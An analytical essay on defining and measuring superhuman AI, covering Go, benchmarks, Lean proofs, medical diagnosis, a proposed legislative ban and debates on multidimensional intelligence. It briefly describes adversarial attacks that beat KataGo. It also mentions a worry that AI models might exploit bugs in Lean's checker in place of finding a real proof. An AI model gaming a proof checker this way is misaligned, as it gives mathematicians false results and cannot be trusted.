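In 2023, researchers reported training a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human champion. Their program played poorly enough that ordinary amateurs could beat it, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. A strong amateur then learned to beat KataGo with the same unusual style of play, without help from a computer.

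Elo ratings cannot represent these results, because they give each player a single number and the results form a circle: KataGo beats champions, champions beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo. A score of 97% would put the attacking program about 600 points above KataGo, and therefore far above every human player, including the amateurs who beat it.

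Researchers have tried to fix the weakness by training Go programs against such attacks and by changing the network's design. These defenses stopped some known attacks, but newly trained attacking programs could still win.

Suppose a Go program wins 99% of its ordinary games but only 3% when the opponent uses the unusual style. If opponents use that style in one game in a thousand, the program wins 98.9% overall and the weakness hardly matters. If they use it in half the games, the program wins 51%. Its average performance therefore depends on who plays against it, and opponents with something to gain will copy whatever works. The average is a sensible measure for someone who wants a practice partner, but a bank that uses AI to detect fraud should care more about the worst case, because criminals will keep looking for it.

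People have weaknesses too, but researchers can't search for them as thoroughly, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to the machine. Researchers can play millions of trial games against a copy of KataGo that never changes, which no champion would agree to. If they could do the same to a champion, they might find strange positions that the champion always misjudges. But a champion who lost three games in the same odd way would probably work out what was going wrong, while a fixed program would keep losing. Adapting is part of worst-case performance, and a test of separate, unrelated games doesn't measure it.

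### Levels above and below the human

Arbital sets out a ladder of levels for comparing a system with people in a particular domain, mostly with examples from chess.

| Level | Standard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can't do anything that its human operators can't | Chess in 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | Clearly weaker, but capable of surprising moves | Chess in 1986, against a master |
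| Par-human | Sometimes wins and sometimes loses | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | Performs as well as exceptionally competent people | Chess just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves its performance | Chess in about 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Far above people, or wins in ways they don't understand | The first signs in Go in 2017 |
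| Optimal | Perfect | Checkers in 2007 |

The comparison group changes along the ladder, from a master to a strong amateur and back to the best players, so the dates don't show the progress of one kind of program against one kind of opponent. Arbital's "superhuman" is also stricter than the usual meaning, because it requires a system to always win. That is well beyond winning slightly more often than losing, as Deep Blue would have done.

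The top levels depend on the task's headroom, the distance between the best human performance and the best possible. Tic-tac-toe has none, because people can learn to play it perfectly, so no program can be superhuman at it. Arithmetic speed has a huge amount, and computers are billions of times as fast as people. It can be hard to tell how much headroom a task has. According to Arbital, top Go players used to think they were one or two stones (Go's unit of handicap) away from perfect play, but after playing AlphaGo they thought the gap was more like three or four.

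A system doesn't have to reach the levels in order. A perfect tic-tac-toe program is efficient, since no human advice could improve it, but it isn't superhuman. Go programs with strange weak spots are strongly superhuman but not efficient, because a person watching the game can sometimes see that a move is a mistake.

The writer Gwern Branwen has a similar scheme with four stages: subhuman, human, superhuman and "ultrahuman". Branwen adds the fourth because a machine better than the best person may still be worse than the best person using the best machine. In the ultrahuman stage, no person can improve the machine's results, and people who try only hinder it.

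Chess went through this stage too. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov invented Advanced Chess, in which people play with a computer's help, and for some years good human partners made the computers stronger. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter that quotes Gwern's scheme, dates the end of this period to 2020, by which time games between computers and human-computer teams nearly always ended in draws. Arbital tentatively dates it to about 2016. The draws make it hard to choose between the dates, because a person's advice could still be improving the moves slightly without changing any results.

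Whether a person adds anything also depends on how the person and the machine combine their work. Suppose a program's forecasts of a price are typically wrong by $1 and a person's by $3, and their errors are unrelated. Averaging the two forecasts equally gives a typical error of about $1.58, which is worse than the program alone. But giving the program's forecast 90% of the weight and the person's 10% lowers the typical error to about 95 cents, so the person's forecast improves the result.

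The best investor in the Kickstarter study may have been in this position. Combining the investor's ranking with Gemini's produced a less accurate ranking than Gemini's alone, but giving the investor less weight might have produced a more accurate one. To show that a system is ultrahuman, a tester would have to try good ways of combining it with a person and find that none improves on the system alone. Chess players made this test fairly thorough, because they spent about twenty years looking for the best ways to work with chess programs.

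### Errors in human baselines

Even a carefully worded claim can be wrong if the human baseline was measured badly. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined tests of natural language understanding (NLU) on which programs were then outscoring people. One of them, SuperGLUE, combines ten tasks, such as answering questions about a passage. The best programs beat the human baseline on six of those tasks. These programs are now obsolete, but the mistakes made in measuring the human baselines are easy to repeat.

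The programs took the full test, while people answered only a sample of the questions, from 21% on one task down to 3% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On BoolQ, people scored 89.0% on 100 questions and the best program scored 92.4% on the full set. With 100 questions, the human score has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so the program's lead could easily be due to chance.

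"Human" also meant different things on different tasks. For one task, the researchers averaged the scores of individuals. For most of the others, they used the majority answer from several people on each question. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority answer is right 94% of the time. A program that scored 90% would be superhuman by the first measure but not by the second. In practice the majority would gain less, since people tend to find the same questions hard.

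The people whose scores the programs were compared with earned between $3.60 and $23.75 an hour, and for some tasks nobody reported the pay. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains some of the programs' lead, in which case the programs may not outperform people who are motivated to do well. On one task with unknown pay, people got 18% of the answers wrong, even though each question had only two possible answers.

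Some of the official answers were also wrong. According to one passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "true". A careful reader would lose a point here, while a program could gain one because it learns from thousands of similar examples and can pick up patterns in how their authors answered. If 5% of the official answers to a set of yes-or-no questions were wrong, a person who knew every correct answer would score 95%. A program that scored 97% would be superhuman only at predicting the official answers, including some of the wrong ones.

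Some of these mistakes are easy to avoid. Researchers can give people and programs the same questions, as Metaculus does, score them in the same way, and report who the people were, what they earned and what instructions they had. Finding enough good people is expensive, particularly for long tasks. A study that paid 50 engineers $100 an hour for a 40-hour project would spend $200,000 on a single baseline.

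### A legal definition

Lawmakers who want to ban superhuman AI have to define it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress, and that violations could carry up to 20 years in prison in some cases. Developers facing such penalties would need to know what counts as superhuman AI.

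The bill's sponsors have described its threshold in several ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, applies the ban to systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A statement from Sanders's office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". Stan (2026) writes in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill as introduced covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

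The same system could meet one of these versions and fail another. A system that tied with people in every domain would match human performance without exceeding it. A system that was ahead in 40 of 100 domains would exceed people in a broad range of domains but not in most.

All the versions leave the comparison group unspecified. If "human" means an average adult, developers could reasonably worry that their current models already qualify. The threshold is much higher if it means the best person in each field, and higher still if it means humanity as a whole. The phrase "domains or tasks" is also ambiguous, because the result depends on how someone divides up the list. A pocket calculator excels in only one domain if arithmetic is a single entry, but it comes much closer to "most" if addition, long division and every other kind of calculation count as separate tasks.

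GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games depended heavily on the software around the model. If changing that software counts as an easy modification under the summary's wording, regulators would have to judge a model by the best results anyone could get from it, including with software that nobody has written yet.

The bill's alternative test covers systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This test doesn't require a comparison with people, and it is closer to what worries the sponsors. Sanders told Cappelletti that a superintelligence "could act independently of human control". A system could meet the test while being worse than people at most things, for example if it were exceptionally good at designing weapons. But whether it met the test would depend on how well people could defend themselves, and a regulator could hardly settle that by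 experiment.

In practice, the bill's ban on systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" might matter more than either test. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of the term as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the "capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including a system's ability to deceive people or modify its own functions.

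None of these requires superhuman performance. Most people can deceive others, so a system far below human level could have that characteristic. Reason argues that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies already use, and notes that the sponsors said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". It also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI use in research. It is debatable whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating it, but a court might not have to decide, since automating the research would be enough and the sponsors say today's models can do that.

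The bill's most precise criterion is computation. Stan reports that the temporary pause on advanced AI would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act.

The department that the bill would create could make the ban more precise by publishing a list of tasks, a comparison group and the margin by which a system would have to outperform that group. Developers usually want their models to score as high as possible, but under this law they would have a strong reason to keep scores on the listed tasks just below the limit, whatever the models could do on other tasks.

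## Where present systems exceed people, and how this is checked

A precise standard for superhuman performance is useful only if someone can tell when a system has met it. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof that no person managed to find. In medicine, the course of an illness often reveals which diagnosis was right, though sometimes only months later. For most paid work, people have to judge the product, and they may not recognise work that is better than their own.

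### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians traditionally look for errors by rereading a proof, and they miss some. Lean, a programming language from 2013, lets them write a proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), this reduces the need for repeated checking by hand. Lean's kernel, the part that accepts or rejects steps, applies the same rules whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

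On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model solved or made partial progress on about 9% of them. An average result took roughly as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

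A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three came with Lean code, which would have exposed the error. About 45% of all the manuscripts did include Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena.

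Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the one in the paper. Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A careless version might refer to "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so Lean would never accept a proof of it. Accidentally adding a condition that no numbers can meet is more dangerous, because the theorem becomes trivially true and Lean will accept a worthless proof.

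Buzzard counts 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that have Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

An AI that solves an open problem has done better on it than anyone before, but this may only mean that few people had tried. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand conjectures, and AI began to solve some of them in late 2025. In an interview quoted in an essay that Asia Times republished, the mathematician Terence Tao said that AI was working through a "long tail of very obscure problems" and solving the easiest. People would not search a thousand problems to find the twelve easiest.

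OpenAI's release probably includes many problems of this kind, and a good specialist might have solved some of them in a few months. But the breadth and pace of the results are clearly superhuman, even where the difficulty may not be, because nobody could have solved so many problems in so many fields at that speed. At three hours each, 372 results take about 1,100 hours, or less than seven months of full-time work for one person. Including failed attempts, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about six years, even if each failure used as much computation as an average success.

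### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians had long studied the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that, under the hypothesis, all the points where the function equals zero, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. This implies the best possible bound on how far the number of primes below a given size can be from its expected value.

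On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks is probably more than people have ever written themselves. No person could check that much by reading it, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it within a day. Volunteers had made four checks:

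- The statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it on their own computers and got the same exported proof.
- The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of the proof with the one in Mathlib and found that they were identical.
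- The proof is valid. Several checking programs, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted every step.

The last check guards against bugs in Lean itself. In *Riemann con leche*, the programmer Joachim Breitner (2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people began to worry a model might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. He has not seen any model do this without being told to, but he wrote a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem.

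The human baseline here is unusually strong, because generations of the best mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. But Alpöge and Claude outperformed them together. In a round-up of the reactions, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and OpenAI's October results, most of which took a single prompt. The Riemann proof is therefore better evidence of how hard a problem AI can help to solve, while the October results are better evidence of what it can do alone. In Gwern's terms, AI is not yet ultrahuman at the hardest mathematics, since a person could still improve the result.

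Checking a proof doesn't show who deserves the credit for it either. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, and wrote out its results in Lean. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog, notes that only hours earlier the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted progress he had made with Alpöge, building on a programme that two other mathematicians had started. A dispute followed over how much people and AI had each contributed.

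The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, deny that the result is a proof at all, because they think a proof should be intelligible and give people insight.

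Their definition would exclude finding out whether the hypothesis is true, which mathematicians have wanted to know since 1859. It seems simpler to separate two tasks, finding out what is true and explaining it. AI has done the first better than any person, but has so far done the second badly in this case. Lean can't measure progress on explanation, because it accepts a correct proof that nobody understands just as it accepts an elegant one.

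### Answers that come later

A doctor's diagnosis has no equivalent of Lean, but later tests or the course of the illness can often show whether it was right. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, and the physicians could use reference materials. Microsoft AI (2026), in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, reports these results:

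| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

These differences are large, and access to reference materials makes the comparison fairer than a test of physicians' memory. But a generalist would normally call in a specialist for such a difficult patient. The study therefore shows that the system is better than a generalist with reference materials, which is a lower standard than matching a good hospital.

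The choice of cases also affects the comparison. Medical journals publish cases partly because they are unusual, while most patients have common illnesses. A physician who rightly suspects common illnesses first will do badly on a set of rare ones, which may partly explain why the gap is smaller for the emergency cases. Simulation also leaves out some of the physician's work, since a real patient may forget a symptom or be too ill to answer questions.

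Later outcomes can reveal performance above the human level, but only if someone checks them. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines a system that can see cancers on a scan that no radiologist can. Suppose it examines 1,000 scans on which radiologists have found 20 cancers. It finds the same 20 and another 10 that are too small for them to see. If the system is scored against the radiologists' labels, those 10 count as mistakes, and a radiologist who found only the 20 gets a perfect score. A year later, the 10 cancers are large enough for radiologists to see, but the system gets credit for finding them only if a researcher goes back to the old scans.

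Outcomes can also hide how large an advantage is. Manheim considers self-driving cars superhumanly safe because they have fewer accidents than people. These cars obey the speed limit, so their accident records can't show whether they would still be safer than people at twice the speed.

Forecasts can usually be checked by waiting for the outcome, which is why the Kickstarter study and the Metaculus tournament could compare AI with people directly. But if a system recommends a drug that doctors believe is harmful, they will refuse to prescribe it, and nobody will find out whether the system was right. A randomised trial could settle the question, but an ethics committee would be reluctant to approve one against the doctors' advice.

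### Work that people have to judge

A video or a building design has no correct answer that a computer could check or later events could reveal. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on work of this broad kind by giving them real freelance projects and counting how often people judge the result to be at least as good as a human professional's.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

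The increase is very large for thirteen months, but with the score at 41.3%, professionals probably still do better work overall. An agent whose work was as good as theirs on average would win about half the time if judges always had to pick a winner. This index also counts ties as successes, so an equally good agent should score more than 50%.

The index doesn't measure how much better or worse the agent's work is than the professional's. A failed result might need only a small correction, or it might be useless. An agent would score 100% whether its work was slightly better than the professional's on every project or ten times as good. The index can show when AI has caught up with freelancers on these projects, but it will be of little use after that.

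An agent that usually fails can still be worth using. Suppose a professional charges $600 for a project, and having an agent attempt it and a person check the result costs $60. If the agent fails 58.7% of the time, a client who tries it first and hires the professional only when it fails will pay an average of $60 + 0.587 × $600, or about $412. This works only if the checker can recognise a failure, which may be difficult when the failed work looks professional.

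### Why agreement with experts can't show superiority

Many tests treat experts' answers as correct. Suppose an expert answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Testers don't know which 80, so they score an AI system by how often it agrees with the expert.

| System | Really right | Agrees with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100 | 80 |
| Copies the expert exactly | 80 | 100 |
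| Copies the expert, with 10 extra mistakes | 70 | 90 |

The test ranks the perfect system last. This doesn't matter much while systems are far below the expert, since most of their disagreements with the expert will be their own mistakes. It becomes a serious problem when a system nears the expert's level, which is when people most want to know whether it has surpassed the expert. TASTE, the benchmark of research proposals, has this limitation.

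Manheim uses chess to show how expert grading fails once programs surpass the experts. In 1970, testers could have asked grandmasters to grade a program's moves, and the grades would have ranked programs well for decades. By the late 1990s, the moves that grandmasters recommended weren't always the ones that won, and ten years later their grades would have been meaningless. Testers avoided this problem by having chess programs play each other. Most work can't be tested this way because there is no agreed way to decide who has won.

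A test with a maximum score has a similar problem, as with the ten-domain scale that stops at the level of an educated adult.

Manheim concludes that for many tasks we won't know when AI becomes superhuman. This seems right when judges can only compare an answer with what they would have said themselves. But judging work is often easier than producing it. A reader can recognise that a novel is better than anything they could write, and an engineer can test a design they could not have thought of. Superhuman performance is therefore easier to recognise when judges look at finished work, as in the Remote Labor Index, than when testers compare answers with a list that experts wrote in advance. It is hardest to recognise when good work looks like a mistake, as with the treatment that doctors would refuse to prescribe.

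Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) proposes several kinds of test that don't stop at the human level. One uses problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can check. Epoch AI has collected some of these in FrontierMath: Open Problems. Such problems are hard to devise, and a percentage score may not mean much when the problems differ so much. But a single solution shows that a system has done something people had not managed.

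Another kind of test measures how far a system can improve a number that has no known maximum. AlgoTune, for example, measures how much an AI system can speed up programs for numerical calculations. A human result can serve as a reference point, and the test remains useful after a system has beaten that result. If one system makes a program three times as fast and another makes it five times as fast, the second did better, even if no person could have written either version.

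Epoch AI also suggests entering AI work in contests where people already judge each other. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'. AI systems could also compete for a prize at a research conference or submit articles to a law review. Such contests have experienced judges and motivated human competitors, unlike many of the baselines that Declerck and colleagues criticised. The comparison still depends on the judges' ability to recognise good work.

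None of these tests would work well for strategic judgement, because no program can check a company's ten-year plan. If a board rejects an AI system's plan because it looks foolish, the board will never see what the plan would have achieved. A system could therefore become a better strategist than any person without anyone having good evidence of it. People could also wrongly believe that a system had done so, because a plan that sounds brilliant is just as hard to check.

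### Why the abilities are so uneven

AI has improved most in fields where a computer can check the answer. One reason is that reinforcement learning needs a signal of success. A model can attempt thousands of proofs, and Lean will identify the valid ones without human help. A post in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* compares this with the way AlphaZero learned Go. By contrast, a company training a model on ten-year business plans would have to wait ten years for each result.

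Automatic feedback also helps after training. According to Epoch AI, long programming tasks with very precise specifications are well suited to "hill-climbing", in which an agent tries a change, measures the result and keeps the change if it helps. Some projects that take people weeks therefore seem to be within reach of AI. Tasks such as making a company's logo look friendlier have no comparable measure of success.

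Automatic feedback probably isn't essential, though. The same post notes that OpenAI did well at the Mathematical Olympiad without Lean or a similar system, apparently with more general training methods. Such methods might eventually work for tasks that are harder to check, although people can still grade mathematical answers much more easily than business plans.

The training data are another cause. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. This suggests that it had seen the earlier problems, or very similar ones, during training. She also describes a network trained to recognise skin cancer from photographs, which was more likely to call a mark malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because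 doctors had tended to measure the malignant ones.

In one example, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since small kiwis still count. Researchers at Apple found that irrelevant details like this made several models do much worse. School exercises rarely include a number that doesn't matter, so a model trained on them may use the five in its calculation.

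Training data also contain far more text about some things than others. In one informal test, Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models got about 40% right in May 2026, while a person could apparently do the task in well under half an hour. This is another example of Moravec's paradox, in a task that combines seeing with reading. Few people write down how they match a piece of wood to a drawing of it, because they can do it by looking.

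Some abilities are weak because a system lacks a necessary part. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories for this reason. Better software can partly make up for the missing part. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 games with a harness that preserved its reasoning.

Mitchell thinks the gaps go deeper than this. People are curious and seek out information, while a language model learns passively by predicting the next word. It also has no body and doesn't care about the consequences of what it does. Her account helps explain why models can write well about things they handle badly. But the leading models now do very well on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which require exploration. If they lack curiosity, that evidently doesn't stop them from exploring when a task requires it, though it might still matter when nobody has given them a task, as in the hotel-software firm.

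AI's abilities also look uneven because we compare them with our own. The economics writer Noah Smith, in the essay that Asia Times republished, points out that chimpanzees have better working memory than people and that his rabbit distinguishes sounds better than he does. He suggests that people evolved to specialise in finding patterns in small amounts of data and communicating them. Computers already had speed and excellent memory before language models existed, and people are especially weak in both.

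### Para-human, superhuman or a passing phase

Smith and Mitchell published opposite interpretations of this profile within a few months of each other. Smith argues that superintelligence has already arrived. In his view, AI combines roughly human-level language and reasoning with a computer's speed and memory. It can read the literature of a whole scientific field in minutes, be an expert in every subject at once and work without rest. He thinks AI's remaining weaknesses shouldn't disqualify it, just as people still count as intelligent even though chimpanzees beat them at some tasks.

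Mitchell thinks AI often performs excellently but then fails unexpectedly. We can safely assume that a person who can solve advanced mathematics problems can also solve elementary ones, but we can't assume this about a model. She argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice, and that a job is more than a set of separate tasks. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Ten years later, AI had not replaced any radiologists, and there was a shortage of them.

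Later events have supported parts of both readings. Smith wrote that he would be surprised if AI didn't achieve superhuman reasoning in mathematics, and the results of autumn 2026 support his expectation. Several of Mitchell's examples come from older models, and Epoch AI's impression is that strange errors are getting harder to find. But in May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly failed one elementary-school problem, though people often get it wrong too. The Remote Labor Index partly addresses her point about jobs because it tests whole projects, but someone else still has to decide which projects are worth doing.

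Smith and Mitchell disagree less about the facts than about what "superintelligence" means. Smith accepts that AI is "jagged", and Mitchell accepts that it can replace human intelligence in some domains. Smith puts great weight on speed and memory, so the argument depends on treating computation as a large part of intelligence. The AI Smith describes resembles Vinge's weak superhumanity but doesn't meet its requirement of a human-equivalent mind, because it fails on more than half of ordinary freelance projects. It also falls well short of Bostrom's definition.

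A reader of Noahpinion, Smith's newsletter, objected that if AI were superintelligent, a scientist could tell it to do their job, whereas people still had to decide what to do and why. This objection concerns central decision-making, and Smith's examples of fast reading and tireless work don't answer it. In a later post, Smith notes that AI has not yet disrupted employment much and that productivity growth has been decent but not amazing. This is weaker evidence against him than it seems, because companies can take years to reorganise around a new technology.

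The results so far look like this:

| Task | People compared | Best AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Proving open theorems | Mathematicians who had worked on them | Ahead, with expert guidance on the hardest |
| Diagnosing simulated cases | Generalists with reference materials | Ahead |
| Forecasting over weeks or months | Professional forecasters | About level |
| Freelance projects | Human professionals | Behind |
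| Judging research proposals | Other researchers | Behind, by the researchers' own standard |

"Para-human" is the best single word for this profile, though Chilson and Schwitzgebel's "strange intelligence" would also fit. "Superhuman" is accurate for the first row, and for the second if the comparison group is stated.

The table will probably go out of date quickly. If the score on the Remote Labor Index rises by even a quarter as much in the next year as it did in the last, AI will succeed on about half the projects. "Diahuman", Hall's word for the crossing phase, would then describe the present period better.

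Smith thinks people may already be close to the best possible performance at things like taste and intuition. Tao is far better than most people at mathematics, but Smith expects that Tao's advice on where to have lunch would be merely sensible. If such tasks leave little room for improvement, AI could match people at them without ever being much better, even if it were far ahead in mathematics.

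Some causes of the unevenness are also easier for developers to remove than others. Developers can add memory with better software and pay people to produce training data about furniture, but they have no comparable way to speed up the feedback on a ten-year plan. Strategic judgement may therefore be one of the last abilities in which people keep an advantage, unless it carries over from skills that are easier to train.

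## Whether "more intelligent than humans" is a coherent comparison

A system that is better than people at proving theorems but worse at judging research proposals is not clearly more or less intelligent than they are. The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks better technology won't settle the matter. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), a post on his blog The Technium, he argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept".

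Kelly argues partly from animals. Zoologists can't rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus, a cat and a gorilla by intelligence, as they could if intelligence were a single quantity. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person. Kelly compares the ladder of intelligence to the old idea of a ladder of evolution with people near the top, which he argues is also mistaken because bacteria and cockroaches have been evolving for as long as we have. He expects AI to bring many new kinds of thinking and would call the results "extra-human" instead of superhuman.

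The computer scientist Ed Felten replied with a baseball example in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. A centre fielder has to run, throw, hit accurately, hit with power and judge which pitches to swing at. These are different skills, but every centre fielder in the major leagues is far better than Felten at all of them, so it makes sense to call them better centre fielders than him. One mind could be more intelligent than another in the same way. This relation, called dominance, holds when one system is at least as good as another in every domain and better in at least one.

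Kelly seems to accept that it is meaningful to say a machine does everything we do better. He predicts that AI will exceed people in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". That prediction could turn out to be false, so the claim it denies must be meaningful.

A reader of Felten's post objected that we know which skills a centre fielder needs but have no equally good list for intelligence. The rules of baseball determine which skills matter, but there are no such rules for intelligence in general. A particular job comes closer to having them, so "better than any person at running this company" is easier to understand than "more intelligent than any person", even if it is no easier to test.

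*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) parodies Kelly's kind of argument by applying it to size. It pretends to prove that no machine can be larger than a person, because "larger" could refer to height, volume, weight or the logarithm of girth times the square of height, and any machine will be larger than people by some of these measures and smaller by others. An aircraft carrier is larger than a person by every measure anyone would use, so the parody refutes the claim that comparisons across several dimensions are always meaningless. But the paper also mentions lamp posts, which exceed people only in "narrow dimensions", and the parody gives no reason to expect that AI will resemble the aircraft carrier more than the lamp post.

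### Savant systems and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more careful case than Kelly. To give a system a single score for general intelligence, someone would have to divide all mental work into types of task, decide how much each type matters, measure the system on every type and combine the results. They argue that if one way of doing this gives the system a score of 3.56, another equally plausible way will always give a very different score. Legg and Hutter's weights had the same problem, because they depended on the choice of programming language.

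Using people as the standard doesn't solve this. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at human skills such as spelling, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes shouldn't be the standard instead. People also succeed only in a narrow range of places, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space.

Their argument builds on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of a "savant system", which is far above people in some ways and far below them in others. *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (Schneider, 2024) puts the chatbots of the time in this category. They could write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they made up facts and tended to agree with whatever the user believed.

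Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a system whose behaviour matches a normal person's across mental tasks. A chatbot could meet this standard only if its developers removed its faults and also weakened its greatest strengths, and they have no reason to weaken those. AI could therefore go straight from savant to superintelligence by losing its weaknesses and keeping its strengths, without a humanlike stage that would serve as a warning.

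Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that "savant" comes from a label that many autistic people consider deeply problematic. They instead use the terms "familiar" and "strange" intelligence. An intelligence can be familiar in how it behaves or in how it works internally. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI's is stranger than either. Unlike "human-level", these terms describe similarity to us without implying a rank.

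If intelligence has many dimensions, a program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle may just have a blind spot, like those that optical illusions reveal in people, whereas if intelligence were a single quantity, the program would have to be far less intelligent than we are. Researchers can reliably mislead image-recognition programs by altering pictures in ways that no person can see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study that found that such programs were responding consistently to real features of the data that people can't see. They also warn that a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities that tend to go with a high score in people.

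Some comparisons are still not arbitrary, because almost every plausible measure gives the same answer. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say, for example, that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

### When the weights matter

Suppose that three systems have these scores out of 10 in two domains:

| System | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Total if domain 1 gets 20% of the weight | 50% | 80% |
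|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| C | 9 | 7 | 7.4 | 8.0 | 8.6 |

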